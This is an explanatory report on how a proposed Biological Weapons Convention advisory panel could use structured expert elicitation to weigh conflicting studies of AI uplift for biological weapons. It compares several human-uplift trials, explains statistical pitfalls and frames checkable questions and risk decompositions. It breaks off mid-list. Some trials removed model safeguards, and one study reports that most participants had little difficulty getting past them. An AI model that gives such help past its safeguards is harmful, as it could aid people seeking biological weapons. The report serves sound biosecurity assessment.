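# Structured expert elicitation for conflicting evidence on AI and biological weapons risk

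## What structured expert elicitation is and why a treaty panel might use it

Structured expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgments, expressed as numbers with stated uncertainty. Risk analysts use it when someone has to make an important decision and the data are missing or inconclusive. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports more than a hundred commissioned applications of three established versions.

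A scientific panel that has to advise governments on whether artificial intelligence raises the risk of biological weapons would have good reason to use structured expert elicitation. The panel would ask a group of experts to read the same evidence and state their conclusions in a form that other people can compare and later check. Several research teams have measured uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than similar people who have only the internet or other ordinary resources. The teams got different results, but the panel cannot average them because each team tested different people, tasks, AI models and outcomes. The panel also cannot wait for a definitive experiment, since the models will probably have changed by the time anyone publishes one.

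### Judgments as numbers

A probability judgment is a person's numerical estimate of the chance that something is true or will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. For a quantity, such as a duration or a success rate, a single estimate does not show how uncertain the expert is, so organisers usually ask for quantiles. A quantile is a value that the true answer has a stated chance of falling below.

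A taxi driver estimating how long tomorrow's drive to the airport will take might give 35 minutes as her 5% quantile, 45 minutes as her 50% quantile and 80 minutes as her 95% quantile. This means she sees a 1 in 20 chance that the drive takes less than 35 minutes, an even chance that it takes less than 45, and a 1 in 20 chance that it takes more than 80.

It takes many drives to assess how good her judgment is. If her probabilities are right, about 90 of a hundred drives will end inside her ranges, with about five below and five above. Statistical accuracy, which many authors call calibration, is how well an expert's stated probabilities match how often the true answers fall where the expert said they would. If 30 of the hundred drives exceeded her 95% figure, she was overconfident, even if she has been driving for many years.

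Informativeness is how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over the plausible range. Suppose that no drive to this airport takes less than 20 minutes or more than 200. Someone who knew only that and spread the chances evenly would give 29, 110 and 191 minutes, a range 162 minutes wide. The driver's range is 45 minutes wide. A visitor who answers 25, 60 and 170 might be as statistically accurate as the driver over many trips, but that answer is hardly more useful to the traveller than the flat distribution. A good expert needs to be both accurate and informative, but experts who narrow their ranges risk missing the truth more often.

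Hanea and colleagues recommend getting a distribution from every expert. This takes more effort than asking each expert for one best guess and treating the spread between the guesses as the uncertainty, but it captures much more information. In the taxi example, five drivers who all say "45 minutes" look certain as a group, even if each of them thinks a long jam is quite possible.

### What makes an elicitation structured

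The field has no agreed definition of a structured procedure. Hanea and colleagues require more than one expert, no unstructured round-table discussion, and questions whose answers could in principle be checked against the truth. They call methods that do not aim for this "simply unscientific", a harsh verdict because they also observe that informal methods still prevail. In practice, the organisers also record each expert's estimates individually and follow a set rule for combining them.

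Several experts are better than one because any single person has seen only part of the problem. Questions must be checkable so that experts who give the same answer mean the same thing by it. "Does AI make biological weapons more dangerous?" does not meet this requirement. Even careful drafters can miss an ambiguity. In August 2026, diplomats in Geneva returned to a 2011 text in which their governments had encouraged one another to share certain information "biannually", and realised that the English word can mean either twice a year or every two years. The versions in the other five official languages were clear. Experts who read a question in different ways will seem to disagree about the facts even when they agree.

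The simplest way to combine the experts' distributions is to weight them equally. The alternative is performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who did better on calibration questions. When the experts answer these questions, they do not know the correct answers, but the organisers do or soon will. Organisers should choose the weighting method before they see any estimates, because otherwise they can pick whichever one gives the result they want.

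Structured elicitation can record disagreements that an ordinary committee discussion would hide. Two panel members might read the same uplift studies and disagree about how many more people out of 100 would complete a specified, harmless laboratory task with an AI model than with the internet alone. One believes the answer is about 2, and almost certainly between 3 fewer and 10 more. The other believes it is about 12, and possibly as high as 35. After an afternoon's open discussion, both could sign a sentence saying that AI "may provide some assistance to novices". The sentence would be true to both views, but it would hide the disagreement that governments most need to hear about. Nobody could later work out which of the two had judged better, and the wording might depend more on the most senior or most talkative person than on the evidence.

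A literature review has a different weakness. Reviewers can describe what each research team did and found, and grade the quality of the work. If the teams all measured the same outcome in similar people, a statistician could pool the results. Otherwise, someone has to judge, for example, how far a result with students applies to trained biologists, or a result with last year's model to this year's. Reviewers often make these judgments without stating them, or leave the conflict unresolved. In an elicitation, the experts read the review, and each then gives a numerical estimate for the target question, meaning the question whose answer the panel needs and nobody yet knows.

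Three procedures are the main candidates for a treaty panel:

- In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own.
- In the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make private estimates, discuss their reasons with a facilitator's help, and then make a second set of private estimates, which the analyst averages.
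- In Cooke's classical model, experts also answer calibration questions, and the analyst gives more weight to those who score well.

The choice among them depends partly on preference and budget. Hanea and colleagues discussed the second and third, along with another protocol called SHELF, and knew of no experiment large enough to compare them properly.

### Who does what

An elicitation needs a small team to run it, as well as the experts who answer the questions. The tasks below follow Hanea and colleagues. The last column is a suggestion for how a treaty panel might fill the roles.

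| Role | Task | Who could do it for a treaty panel |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Identifies the need for the analysis and brings in the analyst | The member states, acting through the panel |
| Analyst | Designs the elicitation and analyses the results | A specialist from a university or research institute |
| Facilitator | Manages the experts and guides discussion without giving estimates | An outsider with no stake in the result |
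| Advising expert | Helps to write the questions but does not answer them | A biologist or AI researcher on the panel |
| Answering experts | Give the estimates | Panel members, outside scientists, or both |

One person can hold several of the team's roles, though Hanea and colleagues think it better if the analyst and the facilitator are neutral about the decision. The chair of a treaty panel usually runs its meetings but is a poor choice of facilitator, because governments will have had a say in choosing the chair. For Cooke's model, the facilitator mainly has to understand how the answers will be combined, while the IDEA protocol needs someone who can also run a group discussion. How much a good facilitator improves the result is unknown, and Hanea and colleagues had found no study of it.

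### The Biological Weapons Convention and its unfinished panel

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It entered into force in 1975 and had 188 member states in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). It has no formal verification system. Article XII requires member states to take new science into account when they review how the treaty is working, but they have no permanent scientific panel to help them.

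At their 2022 review conference, the states set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention and asked it, among other things, to recommend a mechanism for scientific and technological advice. The group works by consensus, which its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, describes as "a solution that nobody likes but everyone can live with". A single government can therefore hold up an agreement.

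The most detailed public description of the panel is in the chair's text of October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Each state could send one expert to a large Review Group. A Reporting Committee of 25 scientists, serving as individuals rather than government representatives, would then write an annual report with findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people, including outside specialists, could study narrow technical questions. The panel's role would be only advisory. Its tasks would include advising on scientific developments that could pose a significant risk of misuse, which plainly covers AI. Negotiators have revised the draft several times since, but in September 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), still described the same design, with a body open to all states and a smaller committee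 to write the reports.

By the end of the August 2026 session, states had agreed to 93.5% of the text, according to the chair's estimate in the United Nations machine transcript of the last meeting. This figure overstates how much states have committed to. It includes passages that delegates had accepted only in informal talks, and Richard Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that states accept each passage on the assumption that they will later accept the whole text. If they don't, none of the passages bind them.

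One of the August disputes, over how often the panel should report, matters a good deal for AI. Some delegations wanted it to report to the five-yearly review conferences instead of to the states each year. In the transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, the British delegate objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the value of the advice. A day later negotiators settled on annual reports, with a compilation every five years. They left unresolved what role consensus should play inside the new bodies, what powers the annual Meeting of States Parties should have over them, and how the text should treat geographical and gender balance in choosing experts. CBW Events reported in 2025 that neither the panel nor a separate mechanism for international cooperation was likely to pass without the other. NTI's *Biological Risks Are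 Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology among the issues that remained deeply contested.

UNODA's official meeting page, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, lists the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026. When it opened, states had not yet agreed on the report or the mechanism, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned about AI in his opening message and urged states to reach consensus that week. Even if they do, they must still adopt the recommendations at a review conference due in 2027 or at an earlier special conference. So the panel does not yet exist, and no such panel has run an elicitation on AI.

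If the panel is created, elicitation would suit it better than its consensus rule might suggest. Under the October 2025 draft, the panel would adopt its reports by consensus "including different and any minority views", and scientists from other advisory bodies told UNIDIR's August meeting that openly recording dissent is often the more useful outcome. Individual estimates would record that dissent precisely. Members could disagree about the answers as long as they agreed that the questions were fair and the procedure sound. A member who disliked the numbers could still refuse to approve the report, so it would be prudent to agree on the questions, the rule for combining estimates and the form of publication before anyone gives an estimate.

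### Data first

Expert judgment should not replace empirical data. Hanea and colleagues would use it only when other data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little opportunity to get more. They want organisers to work out what data would answer the question, and look for them, before approaching any expert. This rules out many questions about AI and biology. For example, an experiment can measure whether students with a particular model finish a particular task more often than students without it, and a panel that polled experts instead would get a worse answer. A panel could reasonably ask experts whether the same result would hold for a more skilled group using an unreleased model, at least until someone runs the study.

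Some questions are unsuitable for expert elicitation even when data are scarce. How much risk governments should accept, or what they should give up to reduce it, depends on values, and Hanea and colleagues separate such questions from the factual ones they would put to experts.

A panel cannot borrow a settled standard from the AI field, because there isn't one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on what the state of the art in modelling AI risk is, and they list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to one common approach. An elicited number summarises what some informed people believed on a certain date after reading certain studies, so it can be only as good as their understanding of what those studies measured.

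## What the AI uplift studies measured and why their results differ

In February 2026, two research teams published uplift studies of novices using much the same AI models, the leading ones of mid-2025. In the first study, participants worked on problems on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. In the second, participants did tasks in a laboratory, and 5.2% of those with AI completed the main set, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference in setting explains much of the gap between the results, though probably not all of it.

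Panel members who read only the two summaries would form opposite impressions of the same models. Design details matter just as much in the trials that RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic have run since 2023.

### The first trials

An early study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, had no comparison group. In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to see how far chatbots could help them plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that the models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, objected that the study lacked a critical baseline of what people could have found on the internet without a chatbot.

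Two trials in January 2024 made that comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the research institute RAND, recruited 45 people with varying experience of biology and AI, divided them into teams, and randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. Graders then scored the teams' plans for a biological attack. The teams with AI did not score significantly higher. Because a whole team worked on each plan, the study compared far fewer than 45 results.

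OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use its GPT-4 model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI cautioned that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models the same year, but gave too little detail about its method for outsiders to judge the finding.

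### The developers' own trials

The next results were less reassuring. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had only basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the technical report published with Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out after these and other tests that the model would give the level of help at which company policy requires stronger protections. It released the model with those protections in place.

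Anthropic set a harder task when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. It asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence work, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already published. Six people had the internet alone, ten also had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview without safeguards. Everyone had 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a single mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

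The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 fatal mistakes and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. Anthropic had decided to regard an average below 1.8 as notable. It reports that the Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one still contained two fatal mistakes. The trial therefore shows clear uplift when judged by the number of mistakes, but none when judged by the number of usable protocols.

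In a second trial, ten similar biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside graders judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no group without AI for this trial, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had helped. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. These ratings are expert judgments, but they include no probabilities and nobody can check them against an outcome.

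Anthropic's more recent statements are conclusions about risk drawn from many tests. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. A panel should keep these judgments separate from the trial results, because Anthropic has already weighed some of the same evidence to reach them, and counting both would count that evidence twice.

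OpenAI's latest biology tests mostly evaluate the model by itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three from November: predicting the results of 21 unpublished experiments, devising new computational methods, and carrying out simulated laboratory work. The same month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data. Tests like these measure what a model can do, but uplift also depends on what people manage to get out of it, which can be a good deal less.

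### Novices at a computer

The larger of the two February 2026 results comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). ("In silico" means on a computer.) The team, mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading LLMs, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

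The headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large gain, but novices with AI got more than four answers in five wrong. The marking was strict, since full marks on several of the problem sets required picking every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

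Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices had not learned to use them well or did not know when to trust them. Both groups of novices were overconfident. Among those who said they were completely certain, novices with AI were right about 45% of the time and novices without it about 35%.

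AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology problems, where the group without it averaged 0.58 and the group with it averaged 0.53. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the organisers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. The organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If Zhang and colleagues are right, some of the uplift elsewhere came from AI helping people find the right source rather than understand it.

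The sample also provides less evidence than one might expect from 57 people and eight problem sets. Ten people without a scientific background did the written problems, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one long task each. Testing the same person with and without AI reduces the effect of many individual differences, but most of the evidence from the written problems still comes from ten people.

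### Novices in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest uplift study yet in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks model part of the work of producing a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Participants then received a goal for each task but no method, and the staff who assessed their work did not know which group it came from.

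The main outcome, which the team had named in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so. Most forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had expected both rates to be higher. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

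Results for the separate tasks lean the other way, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The gap was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that analysis excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of many comparisons. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

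The team also combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. The model uses much more of the data than a count of nine successes, but the team chose it after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished, and partial success at separate tasks may not carry over into finishing the whole sequence.

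The way participants used the AI may also have limited its benefit. Two in five of them never gave a model a picture of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

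### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gave an alternative to a common reading of the Active Site result, which is that hands-on skill is the real barrier and no chatbot can supply it. Working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one core task. The task began with a decision about which of the supplied materials to use and by what method, which people could make entirely at a computer.

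The notebooks show that many participants requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the original count, 60 people in the AI group reached this step and 56 of them requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, so most appeared to have failed at the hands-on work. But in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. The 12 who did are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

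Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. The older models also handled poorly worded questions worse, and novices tend to ask such questions. The finding fits the original data, in which this was the only one of the five tasks where the AI group had the lower success rate. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently got this kind of advice wrong.

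If better advice had led all 60 people to make the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the lab work anyway. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks. Hands-on difficulty still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices failed. But the reanalysis does weaken any claim that the trial proved hands-on skill to be the decisive barrier.

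Some of Rodriguez's colleagues at SecureBio go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The two articles share an author, so a panel should not treat the second as independent support for the first.

### The studies side by side

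The comparison group in each of these studies had the internet but no AI.

| Study | People | AI models | Safeguards | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 45 with mixed experience, in teams | Not named | On | Score for a written attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | GPT-4 | Reduced for the experts | Scores for written answers | Small gains, not significant |
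| Anthropic's 2025 trial | Groups of 8–10 contractors | Claude, 2025 | Removed | Score for a written acquisition plan | Serious help not ruled out |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Several, mid-2025 | On | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 5% without AI, just over 17% with it |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Several, mid-2025 | Safety filters off | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it; pooled estimate for a typical task 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
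| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Removed for Mythos Preview | Fatal mistakes in a written protocol | Mythos Preview significantly better than internet alone; no complete protocol |

The six studies are less independent than they look when listed separately. Peppin and colleagues noted that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been involved in RAND's trial, OpenAI's trial and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial. SecureBio staff helped write both the computer-based study and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. Some overlap is hard to avoid because the field has few specialists, but a shared idea of what a good plan looks like could shift several results in the same direction.

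### "Not significant" and "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A difference can fail this test because AI has no effect, or because the study had too few participants to detect its effect. A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real.

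Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and about a three in four chance of detecting a tripling. For the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

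In 2024, Peppin and colleagues observed that the studies with an internet comparison had found no significant increase, and concluded that the LLMs then available did not meaningfully increase the risk. The trials alone could not support that conclusion. OpenAI's averages were higher with GPT-4 for both experts and students, and an estimate of 0.88 points with wide uncertainty is weaker evidence against an increase than an estimate of zero with narrow uncertainty would be. Their separate argument, that information is only an early step towards an attack, holds whatever the trials found.

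The Active Site trial is still informative. Its pooled estimate makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6. Someone who believed in a tenfold effect should have given up that belief, at least for those novices and models.

The choice of scale adds to the apparent conflict. In the computer-based study, AI raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 5% to just over 17%. In the laboratory, the success rate for growing cells was 13.5 points higher with AI. The two gains are about the same size in points, though the laboratory gain is much less certain. The ratios are about 3.5 and 1.25, because more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, while hardly any could answer the computer problems. A panel that compares "four times" with "no significant difference" is comparing a ratio with the outcome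 of a statistical test, when it could express both results as successes per 100 people.

### Different people, different tasks

It is unclear whether AI helps novices or experts more. Novices have more to learn, but Hong and colleagues suggest that they may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than the students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Several specialists who probed Mythos Preview concluded independently that it helps users most in the areas they know least about. One of them warned that people may get this impression because they cannot spot errors outside their own field.

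The expert trials in the table all ended in a written document, and the one laboratory trial used novices. None of the six studies compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without AI, so a panel that wants to know how AI affects skilled people doing practical work must extrapolate from both kinds of trial.

Written plans and laboratory tasks also leave out different things. A plan can score highly even if its author could never carry it out, and Anthropic says that a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and a successful procedure. The laboratory trial comes closer to practice, but Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, set separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and simplified some of them. The result may therefore overstate what novices could do on their own. But participants had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions, and someone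 with a year might get much further.

### Safeguards and model dates

Some trials remove a model's safeguards to measure what it could contribute to someone who had got past them. Others leave the safeguards on and measure what an ordinary user can get, which may be less. These results bear on different policy questions, so a panel should avoid pooling them.

The safeguards seem to have made little difference in the computer-based study. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them, and conclude that current protections hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the percentage comes from an analysis of what participants happened to write, and many test questions are less likely to trigger a safety filter than an open request for help with a weapon.

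The companies have also changed their safeguards since then. Anthropic now offers one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. How much the model helps a user therefore depends on which form they can access.

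The age of the models tested is a bigger problem. Novices with mid-2025 models averaged 0.28 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions on which experts score about 0.22. By April 2026 Mythos Preview, working alone, scored 0.57, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. A higher test score does not guarantee that a novice will do better at the bench, as the Active Site trial showed. But the gains make last year's laboratory result a poor guide to this year's models, and Hong and colleagues advise against using that result as a worst-case estimate.

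Laboratory trials cannot easily keep up with AI development. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped set it up. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, especially people who could manage operations. METR expects later trials could move faster now that researchers have learned how to run them.

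An internet-only comparison group is becoming harder to maintain because search engines now put AI answers above their results. Active Site blocked these answers, and Zhang and colleagues told participants how to avoid them. Such a group is increasingly artificial, but it remains the right comparison for measuring what AI adds. In its wider assessments, Anthropic measures uplift against what people could have achieved with the tools of 2023.

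### Which results contradict each other

The early trials by RAND and OpenAI do not contradict Anthropic's later ones. All of them assessed written work, but Anthropic tested newer models, and the early trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The most natural explanation for the different results is that the models improved, but the studies cannot confirm this because the tasks and participants also changed.

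In Anthropic's own series, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal mistakes in the virology protocol, while people using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Most of the difference is probably due to chance and scheduling, since each group had ten people and the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The newer model may also have been worse at this task. If chance and scheduling can shift the average by a whole mistake, the drop to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is also less precise than it looks.

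The two studies of February 2026 can both be right about their main outcomes, because a person can answer more questions correctly and still fail at practical work. They conflict more directly over the computer-based step within the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that AI should help novices choose the right materials, but by Active Site's original count, the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. That count has the flaw that Rodriguez and colleagues exposed. The conflict is smaller still because Zhang's novices were wrong more than four times in five even with AI. AI that triples a novice's accuracy can still give bad advice most of the time, and one bad choice may be enough to ruin a long procedure.

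The most important disagreement for a panel is over why the laboratory trial found so little uplift. If the main obstacle was practical skill, better models should help novices only slightly, but if it was wrong advice, the models of late 2026 could help them considerably more. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials may show this larger effect. Repeating the trial with current models would do much to settle the question. Until then, well-informed experts can accept every figure in the table and still give very different estimates of what a repeat would find.

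## Turning conflicting studies into questions experts can answer

Most governments want to know whether AI raises the risk of biological weapons, but that question is too vague for experts to estimate usefully. One expert might picture a student using a chatbot next year, and another a state laboratory using specialised software in 2040. The question also leaves out the size of the increase, so an expert who believes that AI adds one chance in a billion should answer "certainly", as should one who believes that it has doubled the risk. Experts can estimate something more specific, such as what a repeat of the Active Site trial would find.

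The evidence is also much narrower than the question, because each uplift study tested only one or two steps in the chain that leads to harm. A panel has to write questions about individual steps, then decide how to combine the answers into an estimate of the risk.

### From a worry to a question

A drafter can turn the broad question into a checkable one by settling one thing at a time:

| What the drafter settles | The question so far |
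|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Does AI raise the risk of biological weapons? |
| Task | Does AI help people complete the three core laboratory tasks of the Active Site trial? |
| Population | Does AI help novices complete them? |
| Model and date | Would the best models of late 2026 help novices complete them? |
| Measure | If someone repeated the Active Site trial with the best models of late 2026, what percentage of the AI group would complete all three core tasks? |

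The last version, the repeat-trial question, still needs its terms defined. "Repeated" should mean the same tasks, materials, training and eight-week limit, with about 77 novices in the AI group. "The best models" could mean those anybody can use or those that developers reserve for approved organisations, with safety filters on or off. A panel could settle this by naming the models, or by specifying the strongest ones that developers had released to anyone by 31 December 2026, with the filters off. It should also set a latest start date for the trial and say whose count of successes will be final.

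The repeat-trial question covers only part of the original worry. It leaves out trained biologists and everything that happens before and after the laboratory work. It also does not measure uplift by itself, since a high percentage in the AI group might only mean that the new recruits were unusually good, so the panel would need a companion question about the internet-only group. But the experts would all be estimating the same thing, and a future trial could show who was right.

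The experts also need to know whether they are estimating the result of one trial or the underlying success rate. The repeat-trial question is about one trial, so their ranges have to allow for chance. If novices with the new models succeed 7% of the time, more than nine in ten trials with 77 such novices would produce between 2 and 9 successes, or 2.6% to 11.7%. An expert who expects about 7% and gives a much narrower range is therefore overconfident, even if there are good reasons for expecting 7%.

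Parry and colleagues have put nearly the same question to forecasters. For a repeat in 2026 with newer models, the median forecast was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%, with the middle half between 8% and 15%. One more novice succeeding would raise the 2026 result by 1.3 percentage points, only slightly less than the range of the middle half of the forecasts. These forecasts are best guesses, so they don't show how uncertain each forecaster was. The forecasters had seen the first trial's result and one another's earlier answers, but not the later reanalysis, which attributed much of the failure to wrong advice from the older models. Asking a panel now might well produce higher and more scattered answers.

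### Splitting a risk into factors

Analysts usually get from questions like this one to a risk estimate by decomposition. They split the risk into factors, ask experts to estimate each factor separately, and multiply the estimates.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 people a year attempt a biological attack, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI and a 3 in 1,000 chance with it, and that a successful attack kills 20,000 people.

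- Without AI: 10 × 0.001 × 20,000 = 200 expected deaths a year
- With AI: 10 × 0.003 × 20,000 = 600 expected deaths a year

Expected deaths are a long-run average. In this example, even with AI, about 97 years out of 100 have no deaths, and the average comes from the other three.

Splitting the question into factors helps panel members find out what they disagree about. If one member's answer is 600 and another's is 60, comparing their factors may show that they agree about AI and disagree only about how many people would try. The split also shows how little of the risk the uplift studies cover, since they provide evidence about the chance of success but hardly any about the number of attempts or the harm.

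Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. An expert whose estimate of each of the three factors is twice the true value gets 4,800 deaths instead of 600. Ranges widen in a similar way. Suppose the expert's 90% range for each factor runs from a third of the best guess to three times the best guess. Multiplying the three low ends gives 22 deaths, and multiplying the three high ends gives 16,200. If the errors are independent, that range is too wide, because three factors will rarely all be extreme in the same direction. If the uncertainty in each factor is also bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the ends of the product's 90% range differ from the best guess by a factor of 3 to the power of √3, or about 6.7, instead of 27, which gives a range of roughly 90 to 4,000 deaths.

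In practice, the errors are rarely independent. An expert who overrates amateurs will tend to set several factors too high, so the justified range is closer to the wider one.

The factors can also depend on each other. If AI makes success more likely, more people may think an attempt is worthwhile. If the number of attempts doubles to 20, the total with AI becomes 1,200 deaths, and an analyst who assumed 10 attempts would miss half of them.

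Differences in ability also link the steps of a project. Suppose a project has two steps, and half of the people who try can do each step 40% of the time while the other half can never do either. The average success rate is 20% for each step, and multiplying the averages gives 4%. The correct answer is 8%, because everyone who completes the first step belongs to the capable half and has a 40% chance of completing the second. The drafter can avoid this mistake by asking what share of the people who complete the first step would also complete the second. Anyone who answers the repeat-trial question by multiplying separate success rates for the three core tasks risks the same mistake.

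### A worked model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a full model of this kind for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. It covers a single scenario, in which one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation try to cause an epidemic. It has six factors:

- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
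- what share of them could do the laboratory work
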